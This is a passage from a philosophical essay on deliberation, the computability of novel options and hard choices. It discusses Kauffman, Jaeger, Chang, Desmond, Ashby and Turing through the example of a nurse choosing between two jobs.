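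A critic might say that a description of the world in terms of particles already covers every future use, because each use is some arrangement of particles. Kauffman and Roli reply that such a description would leave out functions. Hearts exist because they pump blood and so keep animals alive, and we can see this only by looking at the whole animal. This is a good point about explanation, much like List's point about unemployment and quantum mechanics. But they also claim that no trajectory through the space of particle states could represent evolution. That is much harder to believe, because the particles in a heart follow some trajectory whether or not we describe the heart as pumping.

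Those who argue that new possibilities cannot be computed have a stronger answer to the suggestion that an approximate theory would be enough. A weather forecaster can estimate how wrong a forecast might be because she knows what kinds of weather there are. Someone forecasting the uses of screwdrivers over the next thousand years has no list of possible outcomes to assign probabilities to, and so cannot estimate the error.

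One objection is that Laplace's all-knowing intelligence could foresee everything. They reply that they mean "human impossibility". This makes their claim more plausible but narrows it to what people can state in advance. A process could follow an algorithm from beginning to end without any human being able to say beforehand what it would produce.

### Judging what is relevant

The nurse's two job offers had countless features, including the pay, the length of the corridors and the colour of the uniforms. She had to notice that it mattered whether a hospital would divide a post. Jaeger and colleagues argue that no algorithm can notice by itself which features matter.

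They borrow the statistician Leonard Savage's distinction between a small world, in which someone has already defined every possibility, and a large world, in which nobody has. Organisms live in a large world, where what is relevant depends on the organism. A paramecium, a single-celled creature, has to drill through water as if it were syrup, while a porpoise hardly notices the stickiness and needs a streamlined body instead.

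Their central argument is a regress:

1. An algorithm can search for a solution only within a defined search space.
2. To define that space, something must pick out the relevant features of the situation.
3. If an algorithm picks them out, it faces a new search problem, which needs a search space of its own.
4. Defining *that* space requires another judgement of relevance, and so on without end.

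Since organisms do judge relevance, Jaeger and colleagues conclude that they do not do it by algorithm.

The third step assumes that picking out features always requires a search, but a mechanism can respond to some features and ignore the rest without comparing them. A bacterium swimming towards sugar does this. Jaeger and colleagues describe its response as an evolved automatism, which its ancestors acquired through countless generations of trial and error, and they count it as a basic judgement of relevance. This stops the regress, and an automatism can follow an algorithm. Moreover, if every judgement of relevance needed an earlier one, no organism could ever make one, whether or not it followed an algorithm.

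They reply that inherited responses and rules of thumb only postpone the problem. A rule of thumb works in situations like those where it worked before, so the agent must first recognise that the present situation is similar, which requires another judgement of relevance. This is a good argument against a universal theory of relevance, since no fixed list of features would serve in every situation. But an agent can apply a rule without first judging that it fits, and drop it when things go wrong. The nurse might have thought of dividing her own job after hearing a colleague complain about part-time contracts, without first deciding that contracts were relevant.

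Jaeger and colleagues describe organisms as making rival strategies compete and correcting their errors. They acknowledge that others have modeled this computationally, but object that these models take the agent's goals for granted. The objection is fair, but it is more about where goals come from than whether algorithms can judge relevance to a goal.

They also appeal to Gödel, who proved that any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic leaves some arithmetical truths unprovable. In their view, if we cannot completely formalise mathematics, we should not be surprised that we cannot formalise the world. The comparison is suggestive but adds little support, because Gödel's theorem is about proving every truth of a certain kind, while an organism only has to act well enough to get by. Jaeger and colleagues conclude only that an algorithm cannot capture the process completely,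 and they allow that one might mimic it. This leaves open whether a program could come up with a shared post.

### Building the means of one's own action

The remaining argument starts from self-maintenance, which the autonomy account uses to explain an organism's own goals. A cell's metabolism makes proteins and other large molecules. These fold into working shapes only in the right chemical surroundings, which the cell maintains by moving substances across its membrane. The membrane and its transporters are made of molecules that metabolism produces, so each process depends on the others.

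Jaeger calls the parts that channel such processes constraints. An enzyme is one, because it changes how fast a reaction runs without being used up. Organisms build their own constraints, whereas engineers supply a computer's hardware, its programming language and its goal. Engineers also keep software separate from hardware so that one machine can run many programs, but in a cell the genes help make the machinery that reads them. In *Emergence of Organisms* (2020), Roli and Kauffman connect this with the screwdriver example. As organisms find new uses for things and build new constraints, they change what can happen next, so nobody can state their functions in advance.

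To get from here to a limit on computation, Jaeger relies on the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen, who argued that no algorithm could completely model a system whose productive processes all produce one another. But mutual dependence alone does not prevent computation. Suppose two quantities depend on each other:

*x* = 1 + *y*/2 and *y* = 1 + *x*/2

A program can start with both at 0 and apply the two rules over and over. It gets 1, then 1.5, then 1.75, and approaches the answer, which is 2 for both.

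Jaeger and colleagues would call this mere recursion, since the numbers change while the rules stay the same, whereas the processes in a cell construct each other. Yet Jaeger accepts that programs can imitate this too. Simple computer models can contain patterns that reproduce themselves, and in some formal systems the operations rewrite the program's own rules. He could answer that such programs still run on a fixed set of instructions. But a cell is also subject to fixed laws of physics, and he agrees that organisms break none of them.

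His case then rests on Rosen's disputed proof and on the difference between imitating a living thing and being one. That difference is real, since a stored program has none of the needs that Jonas found in organisms. Jaeger is also right that being able to simulate every physical process would not make every physical process a computation, just as simulating a storm does not produce rain. But if a model of the nurse's thinking also arrived at a shared post, it could help explain how she did, even though the model lacked her need to visit her mother.

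Jaeger and colleagues reply more boldly that we cannot sensibly ask whether organisms are computable if we cannot completely formalise them. They may be right about whole organisms, but we can still ask whether a particular achievement is computable, such as devising a proposal that combines two job offers.

*A Matter of Time*, which belongs to the same tradition as Rosen's work, describes that achievement more exactly. López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, distinguish agency from open-endedness, the capacity of a system to rebuild the variables, measurements, means of action and norms that define its future viability. They represent an organism by a network of variables linked by probabilities, and separate three ways in which it can change:

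- *The probabilities change.* The nurse hears a rumour and thinks it less likely that the city hospital will keep its ward open.
- *The links change.* She realises that her mother's health depends on how often she visits.
- *The variables change.* She begins to treat the share of her week at each hospital as something that can vary.

Only the last makes it possible to express the shared post. This explains what the nurse gained that evening, but not why she added that variable rather than another. It is also not obvious that a program couldn't add a variable. López-Díaz and Gershenson call the relevant kind of self-production "substrate-neutral" and allow that a synthetic, non-living system could count as an agent if it had the right organisation. On their view, today's ordinary machines lack that organisation, but a machine could in principle have it.

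### How wide a notion of computation

Some admirers of Rosen think that his followers define computation too narrowly. López-Díaz, Sayama and Gershenson (2024), in *The Origin and Evolution of Information Handling*, define it as any procedure that transforms input information into output by predefined rules. Rosen's term "simulable" was stricter, requiring a single Turing machine to stop with the right answer after finitely many steps. López-Díaz and colleagues claim that a model of self-producing cells is formally equivalent to a group of communicating automata with memories. If so, such a group could do something Rosen thought impossible for a single machine.

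This point is weaker against Jaeger, whose definition already allows an algorithm to run many processes at once and never stop. The chemical experiments they describe count more strongly against his argument. In them, ordinary reactions in a single vessel recognised patterns in sequences of inputs, and an oscillating reaction recognised the most complex ones. The chemistry did the computing, with no separate software. So the separation of software from hardware, which Jaeger contrasts with living cells, is a feature of digital computers and not of computation in general.

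López-Díaz and colleagues, however, call life hypercomputational, meaning that it can do things no Turing machine can. They cite a theoretical result that suitably connected networks of automata could solve Turing's problem of telling which programs stop. If they are right, Jaeger would have to accept the word "computation" for what living things do, but much of his conclusion would stand. But one ordinary computer can imitate any finite group of others by running a step of each in turn, and it can choose at random when their messages arrive. The extra power would therefore have to come from something besides communication, and López-Díaz and colleagues would need to show that cells or brains have it. Machine discoveries are more direct evidence of what programs can find than any definition is.

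### Planning with unreliable signals

Desmond, in *The Deliberation Model of Organismic Agency*, appeals to a proof from computer science. His larger aim is to treat an organism's agency as a kind of deliberation among competing goals, which he considers compatible with determinism. To allow for such deliberation, he argues that natural selection cannot have fixed in advance everything an organism does.

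Desmond compares two kinds of decision problem. In a Markov decision process, the agent can observe the current state of its surroundings and act on that alone. In a partially observable one, it gets only incomplete and unreliable signals, as real animals do. In 1999 Omid Madani and colleagues proved that problems of the second kind are undecidable when there is no limit on the number of steps, meaning that no algorithm can tell, for every such problem, whether some plan would succeed with more than a given probability. Desmond infers that an animal's signals may still determine its behaviour, but that no algorithm decides how they do so.

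The proof concerns finding or assessing plans across all problems of this kind, so it does not support that inference. An animal that runs whenever it hears a twig snap follows a simple algorithm, even if no algorithm could tell us in every case whether a better plan exists. Turing's result does not support the inference either, since every program it covers is still an algorithm.

The result also holds only if the number of steps is unlimited. Suppose an animal picks one of two actions each day and then gets one of two signals. A three-day plan must specify one action for the first day, two for the second (one for each signal) and four for the third. That is seven choices between two actions, so there are 2<sup>7</sup> = 128 plans, and a computer can work out which does best. A six-day plan has 63 such choices, which gives about 9 × 10<sup>18</sup> plans. Comparing every plan soon becomes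 impractical as the number of days grows, but it remains possible in principle for an animal with a finite life.

Desmond doesn't need the stronger claim, because if selection could not have found the best response to every environment, an organism will sometimes face a situation for which it has inherited no response, whether or not it then follows an algorithm. His example, a partially observable decision process, also does little to support Kauffman and Roli. Such a process is defined by a list of states, signals and actions, and they deny that anyone has such a list for the real world.

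### When the list grows

Standard decision theory also starts from a list of possibilities, and new evidence only shifts probability among them. Shackle thought this was a reason to abandon probability. In 2013, the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø instead proposed a rule for revising probabilities when the list grows.

Suppose a colleague of the nurse's thinks it 60 per cent likely that she will take the nearby job and 40 per cent likely that she will take the city one. Then it occurs to him that she might get a shared post. On Karni and Vierø's rule, the old possibilities may lose probability to the new one, but the ratio between them must stay the same. If *q* is the probability of the new possibility, each old probability *p* becomes (1 − *q*)*p*. With *q* = 0.20, the figures are:

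| Outcome | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Nearby job | 0.60 | 0.8 × 0.60 = 0.48 |
| City job | 0.40 | 0.8 × 0.40 = 0.32 |
| Shared post | Not considered | 0.20 |

The ratio of the first two probabilities is 1.5 both before and after. Economists call the rule "reverse Bayesianism" because ordinary updating would return the colleague to 0.60 and 0.40 if he later learned that shared posts were impossible.

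Karni and Vierø support the rule with an argument about how people rank bets. At first, the colleague should value a ticket that pays £40 if she takes the nearby job the same as one that pays £60 if she takes the city job, because each is worth £24 on average. After he thinks of a third outcome, each is worth £19.20. He should still value them equally, because thinking of that outcome has given him no reason to change how he compares bets on the first two.

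The philosopher Anna Mahtani showed that the rule can give conflicting instructions. In her example, you are staying in a flat that Bob rents from a landlord who also lives there, and you hear someone singing in the shower. You think it is equally likely to be Bob or the landlord. As far as you know, Bob is the only tenant, so "Bob is singing" and "a tenant is singing" have the same probability. Then it occurs to you that there may be another tenant. If you keep "the landlord is singing" as probable as both "Bob is singing" and "a tenant is singing", the new tenant gets a probability of zero. If you instead give the new tenant 0.2 and the other two 0.4 each, the probability that a tenant is singing rises to 0.6 and no longer matches the landlord's. So you cannot preserve every old ratio and still give the new tenant a chance of being the singer, and someone has to decide which ratios to keep.

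Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson object that a new possibility may change how the old ones compare. In one of their examples, you see your partner going into your best friend's house after saying she had to work late, and you suspect an affair. Another friend suggests that they might be planning you a surprise party. This makes an affair less likely relative to an innocent friendship, because the visit now looks less suspicious. Similarly, if the colleague thinks of a shared post because he remembers how flexible the city hospital is, he may also come to find the full-time city job more attractive. He might then reasonably settle on 0.40, 0.40 and 0.20. The rule is therefore most plausible when thinking of the new possibility gives us no reason to compare the old ones differently.

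Even where the rule applies, it doesn't supply the 0.20, and 0.05 or 0.50 would also have satisfied it. This partly supports what Kauffman and Roli say about predicting without a complete list of outcomes, though it also shows that a person can revise his probabilities sensibly without ever having such a list. The colleague could set aside some probability for "something I haven't thought of". That might make him more cautious about betting, but it would not tell him that the something was a job split between two hospitals. The rule has no step that adds the shared post to the list, though a pocket calculator can do the arithmetic once the post is there.

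## What settles a choice when existing goals do not

If both hospitals refuse the shared post, the nurse must choose between the two original offers, each of which serves one of the goals she started with. The nearby job would keep her close to her mother, and the city job would help her pay off her flat by forty. Powers's hierarchy of control loops doesn't help her choose, because she is still working out how strongly each goal should count.

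No unit measures both £1,000 a month and evenings with her mother, but that alone doesn't explain why she is stuck. If the city job paid only £5 a month more, she would turn it down at once, even though there would still be no common unit. So people can compare things that have no common measure.

### Ties, unfinished comparisons and hard choices

The jobs might be tied, meaning equally good for her. Or she might not have finished comparing them, perhaps because she hasn't asked about night shifts. The philosopher Ruth Chang describes another possibility in *Hard Choices* (2017). She defines a hard choice as one in which each option is better in some respects, yet neither seems at least as good as the other overall.

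Chang uses the small improvement argument to show that such options are not tied. Suppose the city hospital adds £50 a month to its offer.

1. Neither of the original jobs is better than the other.
2. The city job with the extra £50 is better than the city job without it.
3. The city job with the extra £50 is still not better than the nearby job.
4. If the original jobs were equally good, anything better than one would be better than the other, so the extra £50 would make the city job better than the nearby one. That contradicts step 3, so they are not equally good.

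An unfinished comparison is harder to rule out, because someone who doesn't know which job is better might also find that £50 doesn't settle the choice. Chang replies with a case where ignorance seems impossible. You are the authority on whether lemon sorbet or apple pie tastes better to you now, and you may find that neither does, even after someone adds whipped cream to the pie. For weightier choices, she appeals to practical certainty, which is as much confidence as the stakes require. You need less confidence to stop worrying about a kitchen light than about a baby left in a car.

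The argument is weakest when it moves from desserts to careers, because the nurse can taste both desserts before choosing but cannot live out both careers. If any pay rise up to £300 leaves her undecided, working trial shifts at both hospitals would be a partial test. If the range of rises that leave her undecided then shrinks to £20, most of her difficulty was ignorance. If it stays near £300 however much she learns, that is better evidence for Chang's view.

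Chang calls the relation between such options *parity*. Options on a par differ in value, unlike equally good options, but the difference favours neither. This is typically because they are very different from each other yet in the same neighbourhood of value. Unlike equality of weight or length, parity can hold between each of two options and a third without holding between the two themselves. The improved city job and the original are both on a par with the nearby job, but the improved one is better than the original.

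### Picking

Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser's 1977 paper "Picking and Choosing" is the classic account of selecting without a reason. Sunstein, in *Picking vs. Choosing*, quotes their definition of choosing as taking an option because of differences in one's preferences. If there are no such differences, people *pick*. For example, a shopper facing a row of identical soup cans has a reason to take a can but no reason to take any particular one.

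Shoppers often settle such cases in advance. A shopper might, for example, resolve always to take the left-hand can. In *Normal Rationality*, a review of Ullmann-Margalit's collected essays, Pettigrew describes this as a second-order decision, a decision about how to decide. The shopper adopts the rule because she doesn't care which can she gets, but an economist who watched her follow it a hundred times might conclude that she prefers left-hand cans.

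A deterministic machine could follow that rule, or use a program that generates arbitrary numbers. *The Concept of Picking* describes the agent as falling back on a causal process unrelated to reasons. The can she takes home therefore depends on how someone happened to stack the shelf, which doesn't matter because the cans are the same.

The nurse would mind if the order of the letters on her doormat decided where she lived. She isn't picking in the strict sense either, because that requires evenly balanced preferences, and an extra £50 would tip an even balance but wouldn't settle her choice. In *Opting*, Ullmann-Margalit (1985) warned that picking need not be trivial, but she treated big personal decisions separately. In her sense, a person *opts* when she knowingly takes a step that she cannot undo and that will change her beliefs and values. One example is someone gifted enough to become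 either a concert pianist or a nuclear physicist. The rejected life keeps a "shadow presence", and the person may go on measuring her own life against it, which people don't usually do after picking a soup.

In a case of opting, the nurse may also be stuck because the choice could change what she values. After five years near her mother she may care more about family, and after five years in the city more about her career. She might be glad of either choice afterwards, so asking which one she will be glad of doesn't help her decide. Pettigrew asks whether decision theory should use the values she has now or the ones she will have later. Picking a job at random would let her act without answering that question.

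### Making an end more specific

In "Deliberation Is of Ends", Aurel Kolnai disputed Aristotle's claim that we deliberate only about means. David Wiggins argued that much deliberation consists in working out what a vague end amounts to. He distinguished a means to an end, such as a cloak that keeps out the cold, from something that itself counts as at least partly achieving the end.

The nurse's wish to stay close to her mother rests on a vaguer end, and she might reason about that end as follows:

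1. She wants to be a good daughter, but that is too vague to favour either job.
2. She thinks of three things it might consist in, which are living close by, paying for whatever her mother needs, and turning up when it matters.
3. She compares these with people she knows. Her brother sends money but never visits, and she thinks he neglects their mother. A neighbour lives next door to his father and hardly ever calls on him, and she thinks no better of him. A friend who lives an hour away visits every Sunday and came the night her father fell, and she admires her.
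4. She concludes that being a good daughter means visiting every week and coming when something goes wrong.
5. The city is an hour away by train, so she could do both from there. The city job now serves both of her goals, and the nearby job only one.

The nurse has reached a decision without weighing her mother against money. But if she had secretly wanted the city job, she might have thought of her friend first and stopped there. Richardson, who defends the view that people can settle their ends rationally, recognised this danger. In his dissertation, *Rational Deliberation of Ends*, he asks how someone can avoid specifying an end arbitrarily, given that her other ends also bear on how to specify it. So the nurse's version has to fit more than three acquaintances. If she treasures weekday suppers with her mother and would find Sundays a poor substitute, that version leaves out something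 she cares about.

Two versions may pass this test. If being a good daughter means "sharing her mother's daily life while she still can", the brother and the neighbour are still at fault, and the friend can be excused because her father has a wife at home. That version favours the nearby job. If nothing else the nurse values counts against either version, she faces her original problem again, as a choice between two ideas of a good daughter.

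Cammack, in *Aristotle's Denial of Deliberation about Ends*, argues that Aristotle meant it when he said we do not deliberate about ends. On her reading, we deliberate only about what is in our power, and our ends come from nature, so specifying an end is a form of reflection but not of deliberation. The nurse can still go through the five steps. But if Cammack's Aristotle is right about where ends come from, she is finding out what she is already committed to rather than adding a new goal.

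A deterministic program could store the nurse's verdicts on the brother, the neighbour and the friend, compare each candidate idea of a good daughter with them, and keep the one that fitted best. The result would depend on her convictions. If she had admired her brother, she would have reached a different idea, and perhaps chosen a different job. That makes the outcome hers in a way that picking the left-hand soup can is not. The outcome is accidental only when several ideas fit equally well and she keeps the one she happened to think of first.

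### Committing oneself

Chang thinks a person whose options are on a par can change what she has most reason to do. Some of the nurse's reasons, such as the pay and her mother's frailty, are *given*, meaning that they don't depend on her will. She creates a *will-based* reason by committing herself to some feature of an option, much as people commit themselves to a spouse or a cause. If she commits herself to being there for her mother's last years, the nearness of the job becomes a further reason to take it, and may make it the job she has most reason to take.

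A commitment creates will-based reasons only when the given reasons are on a par, so nobody can make cruelty reasonable by committing herself to it. Unlike a promise, a commitment needs no recipient, and the person can withdraw it a minute later. Chang does not think rationality requires a commitment. The nurse could *drift* into the nearby job because it would please her mother or take the least effort. She would be acting intentionally and rationally, but without committing herself to anything.

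Joseph Raz instead thinks that many such options are incomparable, and that simply wanting one can make it rational to take it. Chang objects that if a want bears on the choice, it should have counted from the start, and if it doesn't, bringing it in later changes the question. The same objection might apply to Chang, since the nurse's love for her mother already counted when she compared the jobs. Chang can answer that the nurse's commitment did not exist during the comparison, so she could not have counted it.

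That answer works only if a commitment is more than a desire. Chang argues that willing something to be a reason presupposes that one can succeed, just as stipulating the meaning of a word does. But casting a spell also presupposes that spells can work, so the presupposition does not show that we have the power. She therefore also needs her further claims that we cannot analyse commitments into beliefs, desires or plans, and that no principle outside the will could explain why commitments change our reasons. She grants in *Do We Have Normative Powers?* that a capacity to create reasons by willing seems mysterious.

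It is also unclear why the nurse commits herself to her mother rather than her flat, since the given reasons favour neither. Chang regards this as the point where a person makes herself into one kind of agent rather than another. That describes what her commitment leads to well, but it would be equally true if a bad night's sleep had tipped her towards it. The luck objection to libertarians has a deterministic counterpart here, since two nurses might differ only in how well they slept and go on to become quite different people.

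Chang says that the freedom she has in mind is not necessarily that of "being first causes", so determinism does not obviously threaten it. We could build a mechanism that, whenever two options came out close, permanently increased the weight of one feature of one of them. It would then behave like someone who had committed herself. Whether it had acquired a reason or only a bias depends on whether a will can be a source of reasons, and we could not find that out by watching the mechanism.

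### Breaking a symmetry

In *The Deliberation Model of Organismic Agency*, Desmond argues that agency begins when goals conflict, and objects to defining it by goal-directedness. If natural selection explains the whole of *f*, the rule that connects everything an animal senses with what it does, then selection has "pre-decided" the animal's behaviour, and the animal is no more the cause of that behaviour than a robot lawnmower is of its own. A separate concept of agency would then add nothing to a biologist's explanation.

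He contrasts three judges. The first follows a table that takes 25 per cent off a sentence for three mitigating circumstances and 30 per cent for four. She only calculates, and whoever wrote the table did the deliberating. The second, in a show trial, pursues a goal, but someone settled the verdict beforehand. Only the third judge deliberates, weighing the particulars of the case without a fixed outcome in mind.

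Desmond finds the same structure in a gazelle grazing as a lion approaches. One inherited mechanism makes it eat and another makes it flee, and when the lion is at a certain distance the two may balance. What the gazelle does then depends on how hungry and fit it is and whether it has young nearby. If selection never produced a rule for that combination, the gazelle itself resolves the conflict.

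His physical analogy is a piece of iron cooling. While the metal is hot, its atomic magnets point in no preferred direction. Below a certain temperature they line up in regions, each pointing one way, although the laws of physics favour no direction. Physicists call this symmetry breaking. Desmond gives no equation, but a standard one illustrates the idea:

d*x*/d*t* = *rx* − *x*<sup>3</sup>

Let *x* be how far the gazelle leans towards fleeing (positive) or grazing (negative), and *r* how strongly the situation presses for a decision. The equation treats fleeing and grazing alike, since reversing the sign of *x* just reverses the direction of change. While *r* is below zero, any lean dies away and the gazelle goes back to hesitating. Once *r* rises above zero, hesitation becomes unstable, and two new resting points appear at √*r* and −√*r*. With *r* = 1, the outcome depends on the starting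 lean:

| Starting lean | Final state | Time to get halfway |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1, flees | 1.7 |
| 0.001 | 1, flees | 6.4 |
| 0 | 0, hesitates forever | Never |
| −0.001 | −1, grazes | 6.4 |

So a deterministic process can settle a conflict even when its law favors neither option, and it takes longer when the options are more closely balanced. But a difference of two thousandths decides whether the gazelle flees or goes on grazing. The result reflects the gazelle's needs if that difference came from hunger, but is an accident if it came from a glint of light on the grass. The equation is the same in both cases, so it explains how a balanced system comes to act but doesn't show that what decided the outcome was relevant.

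Desmond requires that some sensory input settle the choice, because otherwise the outcome would be noise. He therefore considers his model incompatible with indeterminism, which libertarians think free choice requires. In his view, the decision is the animal's own because of how the animal processes that input, provided selection has not fixed how it does so.

A rock balanced on a ledge also breaks a symmetry when the wind tips it over. Desmond replies that Newton's laws already determine the rock's behaviour. But in a deterministic world, the laws of physics determine the gazelle's too. A better reply would be that the rock has no goals to weigh. Desmond's model allows this, because the symmetry in the gazelle is between functions that it acquired through selection.

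The nurse easily passes Desmond's test, since natural selection did not give her a way to choose between two hospitals. Passing it doesn't by itself make the decision hers. If she grew up with the rule that daughters stay at home, her upbringing may have settled the matter in advance, much as an ideology does for the judge in a show trial. It is useful to ask whether anyone or anything gave her a ready-made rule for this conflict. Determinism doesn't imply that she was given one, since causes can produce a decision without supplying a rule for it.

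### Peahens and bacteria

Desmond applies the model to peahens choosing mates. They seem to respond to at least six visual features, including the number and colour of the eyespots on a peacock's train, and to how fast he vibrates his feathers. Part of the choice looks pre-decided. Peahens reject nearly every male with too few eyespots, and males with more eyespots have lower levels of a white blood cell that indicates infection, so an inherited rule against males with few eyespots could help a hen find a healthy mate. Above that minimum, no single feature predicts which males succeed, and nobody knows why one peacock in a study mated nine times.

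Desmond thinks that the hens may be combining the cues in a judgement of their own. But if they followed a fixed formula that added up seven cues, observers would also find no single decisive feature, and he admits that the hens might be automata. Varying the cues artificially and testing each hen repeatedly would help. If one formula fitted every hen, selection would be the better explanation. If each hen were consistent with herself but differed from the others in ways that depended on her own past, Desmond's case would be stronger. Random variation from one trial to the next would support neither explanation.

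Desmond leaves the case of the bacterium *E. coli* undecided. It swims towards some chemicals and away from others, using several types of receptor. One type steers it towards the amino acid serine and away from another, leucine. When signals conflict, the bacterium may pause, which Desmond takes as a sign that its goals are balanced. Its receptors also work together in arrays. If an array's arrangement were unique to one bacterium and not inherited, that would count towards treating the bacterium's response as its own. But such evidence bears more on Desmond's sense of deliberation than on the nurse's.

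### Questions that are ours to decide

The judge with the table of reductions is like someone asked whether 3,396,714 is divisible by 2, an example from the cybernetician Heinz von Foerster. The rules of arithmetic have already settled the answer, so we can only work it out. In *Ethics and Second-Order Cybernetics*, von Foerster (1991) therefore postulates that "only those questions that are in principle undecidable, we can decide." An undecidable question, for him, is one that no accepted framework forces us to answer in a particular way. One of his examples is whether to see oneself as apart from the universe, discovering its rules, or as part of it, helping to invent them.

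On this view, if the nurse's existing goals had settled which job was better, she would only have had to work out the answer. Because they don't, she has to decide for herself and is responsible for the decision. Von Foerster thought people often try to escape this responsibility by claiming they had no choice or were only following orders.

He concluded that the complement of necessity is choice, not chance. But physical causes can settle a question that logic leaves open. The equation for the gazelle's lean doesn't favour fleeing over grazing, but the equation and the starting point together determine which the gazelle will do. So the postulate identifies which decisions require more than calculation, but doesn't explain how anyone makes them. It also implies, implausibly, that a nurse who adores her mother and has no interest in money decides nothing when she takes the nearby job.

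*Undeciding the Decidable* objects that taking responsibility for undecidable questions is not enough, and helps little where people are in conflict or unequal. Injustice may lie in questions that already seem settled. If everyone in the nurse's family assumes that she, as the daughter, will look after their mother, her brother's share of the work never comes up. She could reopen the question of who will care for their mother before asking which job to take.

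### Telling the answers apart

These accounts make different predictions about the nurse's behaviour. Suppose she takes the nearby job, and a year later the city hospital tries to recruit her.

| How she settled it | A £50 rise before she decides | A better offer a year later |
|---|---|---|
| Picked between equals | Settles it | £50 is still enough |
| Made her end specific | Matters only if pay bears on the end | She compares the offer with the end as she now understands it |
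| Committed herself | Doesn't settle it | She wants more than she would have wanted before |
| A small input tipped a balance | Could tip it at the right moment | Depends on how her goals balance that day |

The last column needs careful interpretation because people grow attached to what they already have. A nurse who drifted into the job might also want a large pay rise to leave. To test whether commitment has an additional effect, a researcher would have to compare nurses who had committed to the job with those who had drifted into it, after the same time in the job. If both groups asked for the same money, attachment to the job they already had would explain the amount.

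Laboratory work has mostly addressed easier cases. In *Change of Intention in 'Picking' Situations*, participants pressed a left or right button, sometimes following an arrow and sometimes choosing freely, while researchers recorded electrical activity. The experimenters describe the free alternatives as "on a par", but they mean only that it made no difference which button people pressed. Such experiments can show how a brain breaks a tie, but they are poor evidence about someone who cares a great deal about both options and cannot rank them.

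The nurse's opinion of people who choose differently in her position would help to show whether she made an end more specific or committed herself. If she took the nearby job because she had worked out what being a good daughter requires, she should think that a colleague in the same circumstances would be making a mistake by taking the job in the city. If she committed herself, she need not think the colleague is mistaken.

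## Where new options come from

The nurse faces a hard choice between two jobs only because both hospitals turned down a shared post, which was her own idea. However she chooses, we still need to explain how she thought of the shared post. A mechanism that could produce such an option would need a source of candidates and a way of keeping the good ones. In the early 1950s, two cyberneticians disagreed about how much the source matters.

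### A chess player that beats its designer

In 1952, Ross Ashby argued that a chess machine could come to play better than its designer. He was speaking at one of the Macy conferences, where mathematicians, engineers and social scientists met between 1946 and 1953 to discuss feedback and control. Suppose the designer thinks a bishop is worth exactly three pawns and builds that into the machine, which then judges positions no better than he does. Ashby proposed using a random source to keep altering the machine's criteria, with the machine keeping the alterations that improved its results. If it wins more often when it counts a bishop as 3.3 pawns, it keeps that value and so has a better criterion than its designer had.

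Julian Bigelow, who wrote the 1943 paper about purpose with Rosenblueth and Wiener, objected that randomness adds no information about chess, so a machine that worked through the possible criteria systematically would do just as well.

A puzzle from Alan Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) helps to show who was right. The task is to find a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. Only 81 works, because 8 + 1 = 9 and 9 × 9 = 81. There are 149 candidates, and the number of tries depends on the method:

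| Method | Tries needed |
|---|---|
| Count up from 51 | 31 |
| Count down from 199 | 119 |
| Random order, no repeats | 75 on average |
| Random choice, repeats allowed | 149 on average |

Bigelow was right that chance provides no information about the answer. All four methods succeed only because something checks each number. Counting up is the quickest, but someone who didn't know the answer could just as easily have counted down. Turing pointed out that a systematic search may first have to get through an enormous block with no solutions. Trying the numbers in random order protects against a badly chosen starting point, and choosing at random with repeats allowed removes the need to keep track of which numbers have been tried.

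As in the two-stage models, neither advantage requires real chance. The settings in Ashby's homeostat came from a printed table of random numbers, so they were fixed before anyone switched the machine on. Ashby needed only varied settings that the designer had not chosen to suit his own ideas.

Ashby was right that the designer of a chess-playing machine who can recognise a win need not know which criteria lead to wins. But the goal of checkmate still came from the rules of chess. The machine could learn to value bishops differently, but nothing in the setup would lead it to value elegant play over winning.

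### Producing candidates and testing them

Ashby came to play down the source of variety. In "Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier" (1956), part of *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius*, he writes that "nothing is easier than the generation of new ideas". A kaleidoscope, a sheep's entrails or a noisy vacuum tube will produce many of them if we interpret the patterns suitably. He thought the ability to discard bad ideas distinguishes a genius.

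Ashby's example is the formula cos<sup>2</sup>*x* + sin<sup>2</sup>*x* = 1, which takes 73 digits to write in binary code. We can also record the left and right turns of a colliding air molecule as binary digits, and Ashby calculated that the molecules in a cubic centimetre of air produce the formula more than a hundred thousand times a second. A doodling child might produce it too, but would just as readily write that the sum is 2. The child becomes a mathematician partly by ceasing to write such false equations.

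The formula has 13 symbols. If each could be any of 50, there are 50<sup>13</sup>, or about 1.2 × 10<sup>22</sup>, possible strings. A computer checking a billion a second would need nearly 400,000 years to go through them all, and choosing them at random would be no quicker. If the computer could instead check each symbol separately and keep the correct ones, the search would take at most 13 × 50 = 650 tries. The symbols come from the same source in both cases, but the second search keeps partial successes.

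Only someone who already has the formula can mark each symbol of a guess right or wrong, so nobody could have discovered the formula through such a test. Chess is a more promising case because partial progress can be seen without knowing what perfect play looks like. If a machine won 50 games in a hundred before a change and wins 52 after it, it has made partial progress. How far blind variation can get therefore depends heavily on whether the problem offers such intermediate signs of success.

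Ashby also considered the objection that a machine can select only what its designer made it select, and so can do no more than its designer can. He compared this to a medieval engineer's belief that no machine could do more work than its operator puts in. A modern stoker keeps a whole factory running by shovelling coal, because his small effort releases the much larger energy in the coal.

Selection can also work in two stages, with a small selection bringing about a much larger one. Suppose Ashby knows two plumbers, Brown and Green, and decides to telephone Green. Choosing between two possibilities is one bit of selection. His secretary then finds Green's number among the 50,000 in the directory, which is a selection of log<sub>2</sub> 50,000, or about 15.6 bits.

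That answers the objection as far as the amount of selection goes. Similarly, the designer of a chess machine might specify only checkmate, and the machine could then rule out millions of ways of judging a position. But the secretary did not decide which plumber to call. Amplifying a selection in Ashby's sense does not change its purpose, even when the person who set the purpose could never have done the search.

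### Ordering a machine to originate something

Ada Lovelace denied that Babbage's machine could originate anything, and said it could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". One reading is that a machine's results always belong to whoever gave the orders. Turing answered that we could say much the same about people, and asked who can be certain that a person's original work did not grow from what they were taught.

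Turing also considered a weaker version of Lovelace's claim, that a machine can never take us by surprise. He said machines often surprised him, usually because he had not calculated carefully what they would do. He thought the claim rested on the mistaken assumption that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows everything that follows from it. For example, someone can understand Turing's puzzle perfectly and still not know that the answer is 81.

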